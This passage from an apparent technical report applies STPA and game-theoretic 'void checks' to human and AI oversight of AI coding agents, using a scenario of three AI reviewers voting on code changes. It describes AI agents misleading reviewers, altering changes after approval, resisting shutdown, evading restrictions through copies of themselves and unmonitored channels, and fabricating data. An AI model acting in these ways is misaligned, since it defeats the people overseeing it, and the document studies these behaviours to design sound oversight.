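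The diagram gives the reviewers two commands and the coding agent none, but in UCA-3 the coding agent adds a deletion to a change after a reviewer has approved it. An analyst who translates only the command arrows would leave this move out. The move has its largest effect on the rule under which one reviewer decides alone, which otherwise has no voids if the reviewer can tell the changes apart. Suppose the proposal is an urgent fix, and both a deletion and a blocked fix count as harm. If the reviewer rejects the fix, the security hole stays open. If it approves, the coding agent may add a deletion before release. Neither vote guarantees safety, so the rule now has voids, even though the reviewer understood exactly what it was shown. C-3 forbids approving a change that can still be revised, but on its own it would leave the fix blocked, so the company also has to freeze each proposal before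 the review.

**Checking the content of feedback.** Thomas (2012) points out that designers cannot make a controller safe if it does not know the values on which the hazards depend. For each such value, the analyst should check whether the feedback would change if the value did. The diagram has an arrow for test results, but with an empty test table the results are the same for a harmless change and a deletion. An analyst who looks only at the arrow will assume that the results distinguish the two, and may miss the void that appears when both kinds of harm count. The arrow for "the votes so far" needs the same check. If a reviewer sees the others' votes only after casting its own, the analyst has to model the votes as simultaneous.

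A controller that only follows a fixed rule should not be modeled as an agent. The release service is a controller in the diagram, with commands to put a change live and to withdraw it. If the analyst makes every controller an agent, the service can save the records after two approvals by declining to release the change. It then counts as responsible for every deletion, and the check passes. That pass is false because the service is a simple program that releases any change with two approvals. Its rule belongs in the definition of the moves. Thomas's reactor has a similar component. An operator and three automatic systems can each order the valve closed, and a priority module forwards orders according to a preset ranking. The module is a controller in the diagram, but in a game it should be the rule that determines what happens when the orders combine. Whether the AI reviewers should count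 as agents depends, as before, on whether the company wants to know that a person can stop a deletion.

**Who moves next.** The reviewers vote in whatever order their programs finish, so the analyst can let the environment pick the next voter. The voids under majority rule remain. The release manager's place in the order matters more. As with the delayed summary, the check passes if the game waits for the manager before releasing the change, and fails if the environment can release it first.

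To model the company as it stands, the analyst should choose H-1 as the harm, make the reviewers the only agents, treat the release service as a rule, and let the change go live before the manager reads about it. The check then fails for a destructive change, and the analyst can show the company a specific route on which no single agent could have prevented the harm.

### Precise checks on doubtful models

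Several of these choices can turn a failure into a pass, and a manager who reads only "no voids found" cannot tell which ones the analyst made. The manager may still trust the result more than an engineer's opinion because it comes from a proof. Simpson warns more generally that analysts often model an abstract version of a system that differs from the system as people use it, which creates "a false sense of security".

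Correcting a model can also introduce new errors. Simpson models a software team whose daily meeting needs both a list of remaining work and a list of newly found problems. The model wrongly counts the meeting as a failure on any day when nobody has found a problem. Requiring only one of the lists removes this error, but the meeting then counts as a success even when its leader forgets to raise problems the team has found.

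The usual reply is that people already rely on assumptions like these, and that writing a model makes them explicit. Simpson supports this with a standard test case for modelling methods, a system for scheduling meetings in which participants may state a preferred location but do not have to. In Simpson's model, the system chooses a location using those preferences, so it cannot choose one if nobody states any. The written description does not explain what should happen then. Simpson also lets modellers attach a question mark to any responsibility that they know they have not fully described. A model that contains question marks can pass only on condition that the undescribed parts work.

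However, an assumption can be written down and still be left out of the formal check. The last row of the train door table lists keeping the doors shut on a moving train as never hazardous, even in an emergency. This looks wrong, because one of the listed hazards is that people cannot get out in an emergency. Thomas explains in a note beneath a related table that passengers can escape into the next carriage, but the train door table records only "no". He discusses opening the doors of a moving train in an emergency as an example of a conflict, yet his formal test would not report one, because it compares only the table entries. If a train operator locked the doors between carriages, the program would still report that the requirements were consistent.

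The reply also applies only to assumptions that the modeller has to make knowingly. Simpson acknowledges that a question mark can record a known gap but not one that nobody has noticed, such as a forgotten test database.

A reported void is easier to check than a clean result because it comes with a route from a starting state to a harm, which the company's engineers can trace step by step to see whether it could happen. Simpson notes that a warning may point to a flaw in the model instead of the system, but either way the engineers have something specific to investigate. A clean result has no such route, so a mistake that hides a void can go unnoticed until an accident. Analysts can reduce this risk by reversing each doubtful modeling choice and running the check again. For example, if a system passes only because they treat the release service as an agent, the check will report a void when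 they stop doing so.

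## Using the check on deployments of AI agents

An analyst can test a doubtful assumption by reversing it, but has to notice it first. In a real deployment of AI agents, many assumptions concern who may do what, and an outsider has to piece that together from published documents, as safety researchers have started to do. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating errors by AI agents like human errors, which nobody can eliminate but a well-designed system can contain, instead of relying only on better training for each agent.

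### Duties without a named holder

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied how a company that develops advanced AI might lose control of the coding agents it uses internally. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a generic company of this kind from the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Californian and EU law.

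They began with STECA, which needs a concept of operations. AI developers don't publish one, so the researchers wrote one from these sources. It has 15 controllers (five AI programs, four pieces of security infrastructure and six human roles) and 21 control loops. On a first pass, they used only official documents and laws, and recorded an absence wherever these did not specify who governs something. This produced about 50 findings on whether the loops were complete and consistent. The documents cover enforcement and monitoring in some detail but contain much less about who sets policy and who coordinates the parties, and four control actions have no named executor.

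| Action with no named executor | Related detail in the sources |
|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use | A model's access can grow over time |
| Assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and summarise it every quarter | Californian law requires this |
| Pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model if confidence in it drops | The company has some ability to do this |
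| Report safety incidents to the regulator | Californian law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |

The documents also omit who writes the rules enforced by four safeguards they describe: access controls, the list of commands that agents may run, automated tests of security-related code, and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running agents. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a long series of individually reasonable exceptions could weaken these rules, and no one would be responsible for noticing.

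Carlucci and colleagues also found that a named party has the authority to expand deployment, by temporarily deploying a model before its audit is complete, but that no named party has the authority to contract it. In their list of control relationships, however, the executive in charge of safety can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, so the missing party is perhaps better described as someone who can pull back a model that is already in use.

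They do not claim that nobody holds these duties in practice, since a company may have assigned them without publishing the names. They still count a missing name as a finding because outsiders can't verify that anyone holds the duty, which matters most for duties that the law imposes. The findings are therefore gaps in the public record, and an auditor inside a company might close several of them by asking who holds each duty.

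A void check would need that name too. If the analyst gives the safety executive the power to pause a model, a harm that the pause would prevent has a responsible party. If the analyst leaves the decision to the environment, the same harm may be a void. The published documents support either way of modeling the decision.

For the STPA, the researchers reduced the company to three controllers: a software engineer, the coding agent, and a team for safety and security oversight. They identified 22 unsafe control actions across seven commands. In one, the oversight team shuts down an agent after it has already produced harmful output. The engineer can also shut an agent down, so a void check that assumed both could act before the harm would report two responsible parties. The loss scenarios give reasons to doubt that either could prevent the harm. The oversight team may take too long to decide,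 the agent may have to cooperate in its own shutdown, or processes it started earlier may keep running.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in people's and programs' work, even though nothing fails. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns:

- Several safeguards loosen together because the same pressures act on all of them.
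- A new model arrives while the safeguards are still tuned to the old one.
- Tests and documentation written by agents gradually become the standard for judging later work by agents.
- A human reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and tends to confirm it.

The last pattern resembles the first loss scenario for the three reviewers, where the coding agent described a table of customer records as unused. However, FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and published documents only describe how they are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls.

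The researchers did not rank the dangers or confirm that any of them occurs at a real company. They expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same sources. The study shows that the methods can be applied to AI developers with little adaptation, but it does not show that the resulting list of dangers is right.

### One controller, one organisation or many

An earlier paper, *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), builds on Leveson's account of accidents to describe in general terms how people lose control of AI. It lists AI-related reasons why each part of a control loop might fail, as prompts for an analyst, then applies the prompts to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

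Their loop is simple, and they say they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems without a single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. An analyst would most expect voids in these systems. Fillingham worked on both papers, so they are not independent evidence that the approach suits AI.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) does address several agents. The Gradient Institute prepared this framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but it does not commit the government to any policy. The framework sorts deployments into three tiers by the rules that bind all the interacting agents. The last column of the table adds what each tier means for a void check.

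| Tier | Who governs the agents | Consequence for a void check |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation can list all the moves and change the procedure itself |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | Each must disclose what its agents can do, and removing a void may need their agreement |
| Open environment | No central authority, though some parties may adopt common standards | Nobody can list all the agents, so the analyst has to treat strangers as part of the environment |

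A company may misjudge its tier. If a customer uses an AI agent to deal with the company's agent, the system contains a party that the company does not govern. For instance, the coding agent might act on bug reports that customers' agents wrote.

Reid and colleagues describe "diffuse causation", in which a harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions with no decisive step, so investigators can attribute it only to the whole set of agents. This is different from a void, which depends on what each agent could have guaranteed beforehand, not on what investigators can trace afterwards. The voting pattern AAR is a void even though investigators can identify two mistaken approvals from the log. A harm with diffuse causes is not a void if someone had a switch that would have stopped it.

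They suggest assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, which closes an assignment gap but leaves an ability gap unless the role comes with the power to act. They also recommend giving human reviewers the authority to stop agents and reverse their actions, which could close both gaps.

Their consultations with Australian industry suggest that few organisations yet build systems of deliberately connected agents. Coding tools that launch several worker agents are an exception, so software development is a natural place to try void checks first.

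### A working procedure

An analyst can assemble a procedure for void checks from these trials and from older safety practice.

1. **Write down the losses first.** Leveson and Thomas begin with losses so that every later finding traces back to something the stakeholders care about. Carlucci and colleagues listed six, including the loss of human control over the company's code. The list should include losses on both sides of a decision, such as deleted records and an urgent fix that arrives too late.

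2. **Start with a coarse model.** Carlucci and colleagues kept theirs coarse because a full one would have been too dense to interpret. In a void check, the analyst can treat a whole team as one agent while keeping the states and moves the same. The merged agent can do everything its members could do separately, so it has at least as many safe states as any of them. A void in the coarse model is therefore also a void in the detailed one. A pass proves much less. Treating the three reviewers as one agent makes even the majority rule pass. The analyst should fix any voids that appear at this stage, then split up the merged parties wherever the coarse model passes.

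3. **Extract duties and powers from documents.** This is the central task in STECA. For a company, the documents include policies, contracts and access lists, and for programs also their instructions and permissions. Carlucci and colleagues recorded whether the sources stated each element, implied it or omitted it. They did not treat silence about a universal industry practice as an absence, which keeps the list from filling up with trivial gaps.

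4. **Mark each item evidenced, violated or unknown.** In their second pass, Carlucci and colleagues compared the requirements from the first with operational research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting. They turned each unknown into a request for disclosure. A company can compare its documents with its own logs and tests.

For the three reviewers, the marks might look like this:

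| Item in the company's documents | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A change goes live only after two approvals | The release service's code and log agree | Evidenced |
| Reviewers test changes on realistic records | The customer table in the test copy is empty | Violated |
| The manager can withdraw a live change | Nobody has tried | Unknown |
| The manager can restore deleted records for a day | Nobody has tested a restoration | Unknown |

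The analyst can then run the check with and without each unknown power. Taking a power away from an agent and giving the decision to the environment can add voids but never remove them. If the result stays the same, the company does not need to find out whether the agent has that power for this harm. Suppose the harm is the permanent loss of customer records. The manager's power to withdraw a change makes no difference, because the records are already gone, but adding the power to restore them changes the result from a void to a pass. The company should therefore test that power first.

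5. **Present each void as a readable sequence of events.** Leveson and Thomas want a loss scenario to give a full explanation and not just a cause. Reid and colleagues add that even when each agent's log is readable, a person may struggle to work out what the agents did together. A formal result such as "AAR is a void" gives the company's engineers little to examine, but they can check a timeline line by line.

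| Time | Event | Why no one could rule out the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager reads the hourly summary | The next one comes at 11:00 |
| 10:01 | The coding agent proposes removing a table that it describes as unused | The other two reviewers could outvote any one of them |
| 10:02 | The first reviewer tries the change on the empty test table and approves | Neither remaining reviewer could stop the other from approving |
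| 10:03 | The second reviewer approves for the same reason | Two approvals are enough |
| 10:04 | The third reviewer recognises the danger and rejects | The vote is already decided |
| 10:08 | The change goes live and deletes the records | The manager does not know about it |

A large system may produce too many sequences to read. Carlucci and colleagues found their roughly 250 loss scenarios far too specific to work with, so they grouped them into 35 general types. An analyst can group voids the same way. For example, the four voids under simultaneous majority voting can be summarized by saying that any two reviewers can release a destructive change, whatever the third does.

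6. **Record the assumptions.** Carlucci and colleagues list the sources behind each control that they assume the company has. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, go further with a tool that drafts hazard analyses using a language model, the kind of AI system that generates text. For every run, the tool saves the model's name, its settings and a digital fingerprint of the system description, so a later reader can detect a change in any of them. The record for a void check should include the harm, the list of agents, the order of moves, what each agent can tell apart, and the AI model that each agent runs on.

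7. **Rerun the check after every change.** New permissions, a different voting rule or a slower summary can all create a void. So can a new AI model, even if nobody touches the procedure, and Carlucci and colleagues' second pattern concerns exactly this kind of replacement. The analyst should also repeat the run that counts only people and organisations, since a company may gradually remove human approvals to save time.

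### Three reviewers on one model

Suppose the company gives each of the three reviewers a veto and runs them on language models from different developers. To save money, it then moves all three to the same model. The control diagram doesn't change, and each program still casts its own vote. But Reid and colleagues list reliance on a single model as a risk factor because the agents may share blind spots. So the analyst reruns the check, counting the three reviewers as one party.

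That party now controls all three votes. It can reject at any of them, so every state before the third approval is safe for it. AAA is still the only harmful sequence, but one party is now responsible for it instead of three, so the veto rule has fallen from 3-oversight to 1-oversight. Before the change, if two reviewers went wrong, the third could still stop the deletion, but now a single shared fault is enough to let it through.

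The table shows how many parties are certain to be responsible if a destructive change goes live.

| Rule | Reviewers counted separately | Reviewers counted as one party |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can veto | 3 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 |
| One reviewer decides alone | 1 | 1 |

Replacing three different reviewers with three copies cannot make the vote safer, but the majority rule appears to improve because the check treats the copies as a single party that could choose to reject three times. If only one copy notices the danger, the other two can still outvote it. The analyst should therefore run the check twice, counting the copies separately and then together, and keep the lower number. Counting them separately shows whether one reviewer that notices the danger can stop the change, and counting them together shows whether the reviewers protect against a fault they share.

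How far copies of a model behave as one party is an empirical question. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure does not carry over directly to the reviewers, because two reviewers who both vote wrongly on a deletion always make the same mistake. The company needs to know how often the reviewers are wrong at the same time. If each of the three misses one destructive change in ten, all three miss one in a thousand when their errors are independent and one in ten when their errors always coincide. The company can plant destructive changes to find out which rate is closer to its own.

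Using different models does not guarantee independence either. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents from several developers worked together to organise an event. One invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it did not exist.

Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own, so that agents don't conform to each other. This conflicts with an earlier result, because voting in turn, with earlier votes visible, halves the number of voids under majority rule. The conflict almost disappears under the veto rule, because each reviewer can stop a deletion whether or not it sees the other votes. Secret votes then add only one void, which occurs when the reviewers block an urgent fix. A company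 that uses vetoes can therefore hide the votes with little increase in voids.

### Channels that no diagram contained

Carlucci and colleagues cite two published signs that agents may communicate in ways their designers did not plan. Anthropic describes the channels between its agents as text-based and monitored, but acknowledges the risk that models will discover unmonitored ones. OpenAI has flagged coding agents that called other instances of themselves to get round restrictions. A design diagram that shows each agent working alone would omit both kinds of channel.

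The omission harms STPA because the analyst works through the arrows in the diagram and so doesn't examine a channel that has no arrow. The analyst can still ask what would happen if the isolation failed, but nothing in the diagram prompts the question.

If the channel carries only information, a void check's guarantee of safety still holds, because it already has to work whatever the other agents do, including when they act together. A reviewer with a veto can block a deletion even if the other two have secretly agreed to approve it. But the channel makes the analyst's estimate of how many agents might go wrong at once less reliable. For example, 3-oversight protects against two rogue reviewers, but a persuasive message might persuade all three.

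A channel that carries files, passwords or requests can also give agents new moves, in which case the analyst can't rely on the check's result, whether it is a pass or a void. Reid and colleagues describe the related confused deputy problem, in which an agent that lacks permission for an action gets a permitted agent to carry it out. In the reviewers' case, the coding agent might persuade the release service's administrator program to put a change live without a vote. If it could, every voting rule would have a void, because no reviewer could prevent the release.

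The analyst should therefore take each agent's moves from the permissions it holds, including what it can get others to do, and not from the arrows in its designers' diagram. Agents that can launch other agents need the same caution, as Reid and colleagues warn that the launched agents may keep running after their supervisor has stopped. The analyst can assign the moves of any unlisted agents to the environment, which can only make the check stricter.

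### What the analysis costs

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Their figures work out to a constant 16 scenarios per control action, although they describe the growth as potentially exponential. The diagram for the three reviewers has five commands, so at that rate a full analysis could produce 80 scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues got about 250 from seven commands because they wrote more scenarios for each unsafe control action.

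Running a void check on a small vote takes almost no time. Most of the work is establishing what each party can do and when, and a company that has already done STPA can take much of this information from its existing analysis through the translation described earlier. Reid and colleagues advise matching the number of controls to the harm at stake, and the amount of analysis should match it too. Agents that can delete customer records need a void check, but a fleet that drafts internal memos hardly does.

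### Drafting the analysis with a language model

Language models can reduce the work of writing the analysis. Raeisdanaei and colleagues have people define the losses, hazards and control diagram, then have a model propose unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, which an engineer accepts or rejects. They note that two earlier evaluations, using older models, found that about half or less of such output was correct. Carlucci and colleagues used a model to write their scenarios and another instance to group them. They checked the results but warn that the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

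Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own drafting tool. Its controllers include the language model, the programs that check the model's output, and an engineer who can override them. The analysis found hazards such as an unlogged model call, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the results. From these hazards, they derived 29 principles, 21 for the analyses the tool writes and 8 for the system around it.

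They then had the tool analyse itself and searched the output for wording that matched each principle. Two strong models together matched 18 of the 21 and all eight, while a weaker pair matched 12 and three. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that a capable model can recover the principles from the tool's design. However, the models had the principles in their instructions, so the test can't show that they would have derived them independently. Without any principles, the weaker pair matched six of the eight, compared with three when it had them all. An earlier run had seemed to show the opposite, but the researchers report that this result did not replicate.

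A second experiment gives better evidence that the 21 principles improve the drafts. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 when the instructions included the 21 principles. With general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, it was 1.05. However, the researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves and have no scores from independent safety engineers to compare with theirs.

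The number of unsafe control actions identified also depends heavily on the model. Tetteh and colleagues gave the same three systems, an emergency brake, a drug infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, to five models, and the average number per system ranged from 45 to 183. The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, so a model can't skip one. But the model also proposes the controllers and commands, and a controller it leaves out gets no slots. A longer list may also contain more errors and repetition, so the counts don't show which model was best.

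Their experiments cost tens of US dollars in total model fees, which is very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time. But without a comparison with human experts, nobody knows how much time a draft would save after subtracting the time an engineer spends checking it.

When a model drafts the material for a void check, its most dangerous mistake is to invent a power that could prevent a harm. If it gives the release manager a withdrawal button that doesn't exist, for example, the check may pass a system that has a void. An invented attacker action is less dangerous because it may only produce a false void, which engineers can trace and dismiss. The company can therefore let a model suggest harms and hostile moves freely, but a person should confirm every power that could prevent a harm, preferably by testing it.

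The company should also avoid drafting the analysis with the model that its reviewers run on. Carlucci and colleagues list it as a hazard when the system under evaluation has influenced the safety criteria. A model that misses the danger of an empty test table when it reviews code may also leave the test table out of the control diagram.
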